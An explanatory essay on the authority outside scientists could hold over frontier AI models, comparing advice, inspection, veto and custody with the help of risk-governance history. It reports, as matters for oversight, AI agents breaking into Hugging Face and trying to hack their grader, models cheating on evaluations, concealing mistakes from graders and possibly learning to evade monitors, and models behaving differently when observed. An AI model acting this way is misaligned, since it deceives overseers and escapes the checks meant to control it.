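# External Scientists and Authority over Rapidly Changing AI Systems: Advice, Inspection, Veto and Custody

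## Who the outside scientists are and what powers they could hold

In the debate over AI governance, an external scientist is a researcher who studies an AI system but does not work for the company that builds it. These systems come from frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Outsiders have tested these models for several years, mostly at the companies' invitation and on their terms. The question of how much power outsiders should have over what happens to a model is newer. Proposals range from a right to give advice, which the company may ignore, to physical possession of the model.

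Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, called the activity external scrutiny, and counted auditing, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points) and academic research as forms of it. They suggested that the people who do it resemble scientists more than auditors. An auditor compares a system with best practice, whereas these people are still trying to work out how the systems behave. That remains a fair description. As late as September 2026 the field had no standard for a rigorous AI audit, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

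### The people

Nonprofit evaluators do much of the visible work. METR tests frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave with different users. Apollo Research focuses more narrowly on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by a former OpenAI policy chief (Fortune, 2026), concentrates on audits, which check a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard.

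Academics take part as testers and critics, and some run evaluation organizations. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads Transluce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies. Governments employ testers too. Britain's AI Security Institute has been building an evaluation team since November 2023 to give governments an empirical picture of what the models can do, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Singapore has an institute in the same international network.

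Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is sending researchers into OpenAI to analyse the internals of models during training. The main audience for their findings will be OpenAI's own staff, so Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Outside scientists can also come from consultancies. Accenture, which helps businesses and governments adopt AI, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

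"External" means little more than that the scientist is not employed by the AI's developer. A government tester, a professor and a consultant with a contract all qualify, though they have different sources of income and different reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

### Observing a model and explaining it

Scientists observe a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. To explain why it behaves that way, they usually need to examine its training data, its weights (the parameters that training adjusts) or its activations (the values it computes while working on a particular input). Most outsiders have only been able to observe. The Future of Life Institute (2026) noted that external evaluators typically send queries to a model and read the replies, without seeing its weights or activations.

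The gap matters when somebody has to decide how to respond to a bad result. Suppose tests show that a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour earns it reward. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes two possible causes. A faulty set of examples may have taught the model this strategy directly, in which case the company can remove the examples. Or the strategy may have earned a little extra reward in each of hundreds of separate training exercises, leaving no single thing to remove. The behaviour could look identical in both cases. Apollo also worries that staff under pressure to release the model will tend to conclude that the cause is the one that is easier to fix.

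Another weakness of observation is that models react to the observer. Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity of the person supposedly asking. The effects were small on average, but when the supposed asker worked at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that newer ones no longer do, which makes the adjustment harder to detect.

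### How a frontier model changes

A frontier model goes through a series of versions as it is trained. It first learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A later phase, post-training, shapes its behaviour. The company shows the model examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and has a grader (a program or another model) score the attempts. The training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. At intervals the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave quite differently.

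The company also intervenes during training. If the model starts exploiting a badly written grader, engineers may fix the grader and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or they may add training material to overwrite the bad habit. Apollo Research considers each repair potentially reasonable, but points out that many of them together amount to a second round of training that selects for models whose faults nobody can see.

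Company staff use new models internally before release, often to build the next model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of AI agents working inside those firms.

AI systems also keep changing after release. Companies revise safeguards, and users discover untested abilities through clever prompting or by connecting the model to other software. Companies then release successors. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of seven successive OpenAI versions, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, roughly one every eight weeks. For two of the seven, Apollo tested a near-final checkpoint, so the pre-release tests did not always cover the exact model that customers received.

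A single test at the end of training covers only one version of the model at one time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, before the test takes place. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testing the model alone will not reveal those procedures. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that external evaluators often have limited time, access and information as well.

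Testing a model before release can leave its abilities very uncertain, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours, far outside the range the tests can measure, if it counted as success. METR treated neither number as a robust measurement.

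The model had also concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort in this, reasoning that a company able to catch such open faults would probably catch worse ones. It worried about later models that misbehave less, because training might have either removed the tendency or taught the model to evade the monitors. METR held that no ordinary test before release could distinguish between the two without deep access to the company's internal systems.

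Testing during training might not succeed. Apollo, which intends to do this work itself and so has an interest in the answer, says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect halfway through training than at the end. Its case for testing during training depends on the possibility that a bad tendency is visible for a while before further training hides it.

### Four levels of power

In an **advisory role**, the scientist reports findings or recommendations, and someone else is free to ignore them. OpenAI describes outside assessments this way, as evidence that helps inform its release decisions. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was advisory. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change any conclusions, but METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

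**Inspection authority** is a secured right to see systems and records, publish findings and contact the company's board, without the power to stop anything. Its fullest public description is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, unfiltered contact with the board, and the same access as the senior employees who assess risk. The company could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and on narrow grounds such as security or privacy. None of the letter's five conditions gives an evaluator a say in whether training continues. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, provide part of this authority.

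**Decision authority** is the power to approve, delay or block a model's training, internal use or release. These are separate decisions, so a scientist who could veto only the release could not stop the company from using the model in-house.

**Custodial authority** is possession of the system itself, or of a key without which nobody can run or change it. Present practice is far from this, since most evaluators cannot even look at the weights. The most similar technology is probably the secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an auditor can examine sensitive material without taking it away. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens of AVERI, who places the enclave midway between sharing everything and sharing nothing. But an auditor working in an enclave has only the power to inspect, because the company keeps the model.

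Outside scientists can hold one of these levels of authority without holding the levels below it. A panel could hold a veto but see only the documents that the company chose to send it. A laboratory could hold a key under a contract that forbade it to publish anything. An inspector might see everything the company does and still have little influence on its decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions. Companies also have a veto, because whoever controls access can in effect block any scrutiny, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out.

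### One finding at four levels

In an invented case, a company is ten weeks into a twenty-week training run. A scientist from a nonprofit evaluator is testing the latest checkpoint on programming tasks. She sees that the model often notes its mistakes in its private reasoning but leaves them out of the report that the grader will score. A checkpoint from three weeks earlier did this far less. She thinks the model has learned to hide its mistakes from graders. She could be wrong, because the wording of her tasks may have provoked the behaviour, a possibility that METR raises about its own results.

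If she is an adviser, she reports the finding to the safety team that invited her, and the team decides who else to tell. Only the company can stop the run. It might pause to look for the cause, or it might add some examples of candid-looking reports and continue. The finished model could then pass a test whether or not it still had the habit. If she was mistaken, the company is responsible for whatever it did on her advice, because it made the decision. Her reputation suffers, and she may not be invited again.

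With inspection authority, she can also check the training records to see whether a faulty grader has been rewarding the omissions, and compare her results with the company's own monitoring, before she reports anything. She then takes the finding to the board and, after the company has had a chance to request redactions, to the public. The company still decides whether to stop the run, but directors, customers and legislators would now know if its executives continued it. A false alarm at this level does public damage, and she has to correct the report and defend her methods publicly. She may also be sued, which is why the signatories of the evaluators' letter asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

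If she has decision authority over training, she can halt the run herself. The company would know immediately, but the public may never find out, because a veto doesn't include a right to publish. If her finding is wrong, the company bears the cost of idle computers and a late product. The responsibility is hers, but whether anyone can hold her to it depends on the law or contract that gave her the power. It would be at least as awkward if she investigated the concealment, judged it harmless and let the run continue, and it proved serious, because the company could then say that an independent scientist had approved. Anthropic has already ruled out that excuse for its current evaluators, who have no such power. When it announced the Accenture partnership, it wrote that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility.

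Under custodial authority, an outside scientist's institute holds a key that the company needs for each new stage of training. She can stop the run by declining to use the key, and nobody at the company can resume it without her. Depending on the arrangement, the company's engineers may also be unable to load the checkpoint and see whether she is right, so the company has to rely on her for information about its own model. Her institute is responsible for false alarms and for anything that happens to what it holds, including theft. Theft is especially serious because nobody can recall a model once its weights have leaked.

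### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition of advocates wrote a protest letter, released by ARI (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI. On 28 July 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a call for new ways to regulate automated AI development (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei,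 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month. METR's team had begun work inside Anthropic by 15 October. On 5 November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). OpenAI signed up its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, but researchers complained that the access was narrower than Altman had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By the start of December Anthropic's chief executive was also asking for legislation on embedded evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

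## The case for advice only

Of the four roles, advising gives scientists the least power, and many of its defenders want to keep it that way on principle. They want scientists to assess how dangerous a model is and tell everyone concerned, but they want the decision about what to do next to rest with someone who can be removed or sued if it goes badly. That person may ignore good advice, but an expert with a veto can also be wrong, and voters have no obvious way to remove her.

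The argument for limiting scientists to advice is that their expertise covers only part of a release decision. A scientist who has tested a model for months may know better than anyone how likely it is to do harm. But deciding whether to release it also requires judging how much benefit people should give up to avoid that harm, and she has no special knowledge of that.

### The decision in numbers

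Suppose there is a chance p that releasing a model would cause serious harm, and call the resulting loss L. If the company holds back a model that would have been safe, people lose whatever good it would have done them. Call that cost C. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of pL. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the sacrifice is wasted only if the model was safe. Holding back is right when

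pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

Suppose the scientists agree that p is 5%. Someone who thinks the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay has a threshold of 1% and should hold the model back. Someone who thinks it would be only nine times as bad has a threshold of 10% and should release the model. These two people may agree about every test result and still reach different decisions, because scientists can estimate p but someone has to choose the ratio of L to C.

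Parts of L and C are factual, and economists or epidemiologists can help with them. But a single figure for L has to combine deaths, stolen data and perhaps a shift of power between countries, and no measurement will determine how to weigh these harms against each other.

Officials can also use the formula to judge when more science would help. Suppose credible estimates of p run from 1% to 20%. Anyone who puts the ratio of L to C above 99 should hold the model back whichever estimate is right, and anyone who puts it below 4 should release it. Further testing can change the decision only for people in between. An official who asks for more evidence without saying roughly where her threshold lies may be asking for evidence that couldn't change her decision.

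This simplified picture allows only two choices, but a company could also release the model to a few customers or wait three months. It also assumes that holding the model back prevents the harm, which is false if a rival is about to release something similar. If anything, these complications strengthen the case for an accountable decision-maker, because someone whose expertise is in testing models is poorly placed to guess what a rival will do.

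### Questions that science cannot answer

Even p may be impossible to determine. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made this point about nuclear power in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

One of Weinberg's examples is the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Weinberg calculated that checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and still 195 million at 60%.

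Another trans-scientific question is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could list the ways components might fail and multiply the probabilities to get an estimate of something like one accident in ten million reactor-years. But nobody could prove that the list was complete, and testing the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg also counted value judgements as trans-scientific, along with predictions about particular people, such as what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis.

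Estimating the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe resembles the reactor problem, but without the failure statistics that reactor engineers had for valves and control rods. An early reply to Weinberg, a letter in the journal *Minerva*, distinguished questions that are unanswerable in principle from those that are unanswerable only with present knowledge. Better tools for examining models might one day make p a scientific question, but no tool will do the same for the ratio of L to C.

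Weinberg thought scientists' one essential duty in such disputes was to say where the science ends, and that many of them failed at it. In the dispute over low-level radiation, he wrote, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable. He proposed that scientists settle everything science could settle, that opposing experts then argue the rest before a board, and that questions of value be left to politics.

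Weinberg also had some evidence that involving the public does not make technology more dangerous. American reactors, designed amid noisy public argument, had containment shells. Soviet pressurised-water reactors had none until shortly before he wrote, because Soviet engineers did not consider the accident the shells were meant to contain credible. This is only one comparison, and Weinberg conceded that an influential American advisory committee on reactor safety might explain the difference. He also conceded that publicity could force a decision before the experiments were finished, and he feared this was happening with emergency cooling systems.

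Weinberg's argument complicates the formula's division of labour. If p is itself trans-scientific, an adviser's estimate of 5% is partly a judgement, and a decision-maker would be wrong to treat it as a measurement. That is a reason to ask advisers for ranges and for their reasoning. It hardly shows that they should make the decision themselves, because their expertise gives them less claim to authority when the science settles less of the question.

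### Separating assessment from management

A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, turned the division of labour into administrative practice. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), dealt mainly with chemicals that might cause cancer. The committee defined risk assessment as identifying a hazard, relating dose to response, estimating exposure, and describing the resulting risk. It defined risk management as the choice among possible regulations, in which officials weigh the assessment against costs, law and politics.

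The committee wanted agencies to keep these two activities distinct in their thinking, and to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. It did not want to move the assessors into a separate institution, where they might lose touch with the decisions their work was for. It also admitted that assessors constantly have to choose between assumptions when the evidence cannot settle the choice, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. It recommended writing guidelines for those choices in advance, so that nobody could adjust them to suit a particular chemical.

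Publication is the most useful part of this for AI. If an outside estimate of p at 5% is published before a release, the executives who go ahead have to take responsibility for judging that 5% was acceptable. They cannot later say that the science left them no choice. The same applies to officials who block a model.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that assessment and management could be separated so cleanly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the committees that advised American regulators on drugs, pesticides and air pollution. She found that advisers and agencies negotiated the boundary between science and policy, and that advice carried more authority when they had room to negotiate it. In her account, a good committee produces a "serviceable truth", knowledge sound enough for other scientists to accept and usable by someone who has to decide now. *Trans-science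 as a Vocation*, a later essay on Weinberg, goes further and treats facts and values as necessarily entangled in expertise, because liberal democracies use experts to make their decisions legitimate.

If Jasanoff is right, nobody can define an adviser's role permanently. But her work does little to support rule by experts, because advisers who help shape policy while presenting their work as science need someone accountable above them even more.

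### Four roles for scientists

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions without saying what to prefer. The Swiss science site naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker sets out the range of options and their likely consequences, and leaves the choice to others.

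For the model with a 5% chance of serious harm, the pure scientist publishes a paper on the test method. When the minister asks about the risk, the arbiter says "about 5%". The advocate says "do not release it". The honest broker explains that a full release carries a 5% risk, and that she would expect perhaps 2% if only vetted customers had access. She adds that three more months of testing might narrow the estimate but would delay any benefits from the model.

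Pielke's scheme also involves a view of democracy. According to *American Scientist*, pure scientists and issue advocates fit a politics of competing interest groups, in which experts use their knowledge to support one side or another, while arbiters and honest brokers belong to a politics in which experts clarify the choices and others make them. Advice-only systems need arbiters and honest brokers.

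Pielke had no objection to open advocacy, but he worried about advocates who pose as arbiters. A scientist who reports that a model's risk is "unacceptable" has already chosen a ratio of L to C, and unless she says so, an official may mistake that choice for a finding. A good reason to use committees is that, as Pielke has since written in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, it is really difficult for any one person to act as arbiter or honest broker, because everybody has biases and nobody knows everything relevant.

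Some critics think the honest broker is a fiction. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some constituency. Its ideal is an analyst who admits whose side they are on and still tries to help solve the common problem. The two ideals may differ little in practice on a committee whose members disagree.

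### Value judgements inside the estimate

Philosophers of science have a deeper objection. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements simply by doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Declaring the drug safe requires more evidence than approving the buckles. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

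Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others act on it, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. This is exactly what the formula requires of them. Rudner had foreseen this reply and argued that a scientist who reports that p is 5% has accepted that claim, and so had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough.

Heather Douglas strengthened the objection in 2000 by examining the choices scientists make before they state a conclusion. Her main case was dioxin, a toxic by-product of industry. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 counted different numbers of cancers. Calling a borderline case malignant risks needless regulation, while calling it benign risks harm to the public. The probability that reaches the minister already depends on many such choices.

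AI evaluators face the same difficulty. METR got two very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on whether it counted the model's cheating as failure or success. METR could not have determined by experiment which scoring was right, because that depends on what one is worried about.

One reply is to publish both figures, as METR did, and let readers choose. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can usually avoid settling the contested choices themselves by hedging their conclusions until nobody could reasonably dispute them. The National Research Council's answer was to write guidelines beforehand, so that an accountable body makes the important choices in public. For instance, a government could instruct evaluators to count every ambiguous result as a sign of danger, and take responsibility for the false alarms.

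None of these removes the problem. An evaluation involves hundreds of small choices, and a report that gave results for every combination would be useless to a minister. Rudner and Douglas are right that the adviser has some unelected influence over the outcome, but that is a poor reason to give her the rest of the decision too. Douglas herself wanted to limit this influence. In her view, a scientist's values may help settle how much evidence is enough but may never replace it.

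### The company or the government

"Scientists advise, accountable people decide" leaves open who the accountable people are. Most external evaluators today work under arrangements in which the company decides. Other arrangements would leave the decision to an elected government. These are very different systems, though the scientist may do the same work in both.

There are decent arguments for letting the company decide. Its staff know the model best, and they can withdraw it within hours. It answers to its investors and the courts, and nobody else shares the blame if it decides badly. But the company may bear only part of the harm from a bad release, which raises its threshold in the formula. Suppose the harm to society would be 99 times the loss from a needless delay, and the company would bear all of that loss but only a tenth of the harm. The ratio for the company is then 9.9, and its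 threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. At p = 5%, it releases a model that a government counting everybody's losses would hold back.

A company that earns little from a very useful model and fears large lawsuits will instead be too cautious. It is hard to see how this could happen with the worst harms, though, because a company can lose no more than it owns, so it pays for a smaller share of the damage as the disaster gets larger.

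Weinberg and the National Research Council both had governments in mind. In the American reactor hearings that Weinberg described, the applicant could argue its case, but it could not build until a licensing board found reasonable assurance of public health and safety. People who cite this tradition to defend letting AI companies judge their own models need a further argument.

Leaving the decision to government also has problems. Voters can remove their own government, but a model can injure people in countries that had no say in its release. Officials may also know too little to use the advice they get. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A government that makes the decision also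 needs real power over the companies, so keeping scientists in an advisory role is compatible with strict regulation, as long as officials hold the power to block a model.

### Advisory bodies for AI

Three large scientific bodies follow the advisory model. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. About a hundred experts review the published research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. They make no policy recommendations and cannot compel a company to answer questions. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

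The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs, but it may not cover military AI. Its co-chairs can address the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution gives the panel no right to information from companies and does not oblige governments to reply.

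The United States still objected to the panel. An American official told the UN that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reported. The panel can only write reports, so the objection is odd unless writing the reference document on a subject is already a kind of authority, as Jasanoff might think.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In a release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That fits the formula, under which people should act on a 5% chance without waiting for proof. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He considered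 the attempt at neutrality itself political, because governments will copy the definition into their policies. Choosing a definition is another value judgment made before any estimate.

On 21 September the panel released its first brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping this incident is no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable agents. The brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign of safety, an approach Weinberg would probably have approved of.

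That same week, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that frontier AI needed licensing (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In Pielke's terms, this is issue advocacy. Bengio is entitled to advocate, but a diplomat who had read the brief on Monday might well have mistaken the licensing proposal for the panel's scientific conclusion. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for developing countries, had warned more generally in June that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Council on Foreign Relations).

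The scientific panel created by the EU's AI Act comes closest to power, since it advises a regulator that can act. Its 60 members, who also include Bengio, were appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the Act's stricter "systemic risk" category.

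The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures from the company or close the alert. It can also ask for more information, and the two weeks start only once the file is complete.

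If the panel wants documents from a company for its own work, a third of the members must back the request, and the AI Office may refuse. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons for refusing documents but not for closing an alert, which seems the wrong way round, since an alert is more serious. The Act's explanatory Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

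Individual members of the scientific panel can come closer to inspection, because the Commission may appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). They then act under the Commission's authority and have none of their own.

The panel's most visible work by late November concerned the incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside organizations. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say in which cases models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) wrote in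 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported some doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test at all, so lawyers still had to establish what the regulator could do with the companies' answers.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Advisers with no power can still lose their position. David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult the council before changing a drug's legal class, but they can reject its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the least serious, and the government moved it up to class B. The next year the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and the government refused.

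In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him at the end of the month, arguing that a man could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt answered that he had been speaking as an academic about the evidence. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

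Johnson was right in one respect, because the class of a drug depends on more than its harmfulness. Even ranking harms requires value judgements, such as how to weigh addiction against liver disease or crime. The case for advice only doesn't oblige a minister to accept such a ranking, but it does depend on the public being able to see the evidence and judge what the minister did with it. By removing Nutt for describing that evidence in public, Johnson made it riskier for the next adviser to do so. In 2010 the government published principles that protected advisers' academic freedom and, in return, asked advisers to respect its right to decide.

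The European Commission would find it harder to dismiss an adviser for disagreeing publicly, as Johnson did. It may dismiss a panel member who loses independence or breaks confidentiality, but the implementing regulation does not list public disagreement among the grounds. However, the Commission chooses whom to reappoint every two years, and a member who wants another term may be reluctant to criticise it. Scientists who advise a company have less protection than Nutt had. Their contracts often restrict what they can publish, and while Nutt's dismissal was front-page news, a company can drop a critic quietly by letting the contract run out.

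## The case for inspection without a veto

An adviser to an AI company sees only what the company chooses to show her and may publish only what her contract allows. Supporters of a middle view want to remove both limits but leave the company in charge of its decisions. They would give outside scientists the authority to inspect, with deep access, full control over what they write and direct contact with the board.

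On this view, someone accountable should still make the decision. But much of the evidence about p, the chance of serious harm, is inside the company, and outsiders can't judge the decision without it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that are hard to examine from outside: whether the company's monitors cover the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models behave as intended at every stage of training and use.

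They also described two trials from 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

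### How exposure creates pressure

An inspector without a veto depends on other people's reactions. The formula from the case for advice shows how strong those reactions need to be. In that example, a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm released a model with a 5% chance of causing it. Now suppose an outside scientist publishes the 5% estimate before the release. If the harm occurs, injured people can show in court that the executives knew the risk, and customers have less reason to forgive them. The company should then expect to bear a larger share of the harm. Call that share s. The company holds the model back when

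psL > (1 − p)C.

With p at 5% and L at 99 times C, s has to exceed about 19%. Publication would therefore change the decision if it roughly doubled the company's share of the harm, which is far less than making the company bear all of it.

Bad publicity can also cause the company an immediate loss, whether or not any harm follows. If s stays at a tenth, a loss of a little under half of C is enough to make the company delay. The same report puts less pressure on a company that is afraid of falling behind. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a delay may cost the company twice as much as it costs society, because its customers will leave, and s then has to reach about 38%.

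The board is the most direct audience, because directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. They can also see evidence that the public can't. Employees and recruits matter too, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his November essay, he wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few of these conversations, he wrote, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible in an industry that competes hard for researchers. He also reported that he sometimes saw a similar effect with customers and the media.

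Legislators are a slower audience. They can't use a report to stop next week's release, but they can use it to write a law.

All of these people need the inspector to tell them something the company has not. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI has sped up its research are a good example. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR's staff later read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative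 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's findings on Anthropic's pace worried others in the field, some of whom called for new regulation of AI that builds AI. METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down, but its findings made it harder to describe the company's position as comfortable.

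The same work exposed a weakness in the approach. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, but the redactions left the public with METR's conclusions and only part of the evidence for them.

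Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety was premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Readers can reasonably trust an auditor's verdict without seeing the accounts if the auditor applies an agreed method, but when experts disagree about the method, other scientists need to interpret the evidence themselves. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports Cotra's point.

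### Amodei's proposal

The middle view gained an influential supporter when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack their grader. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

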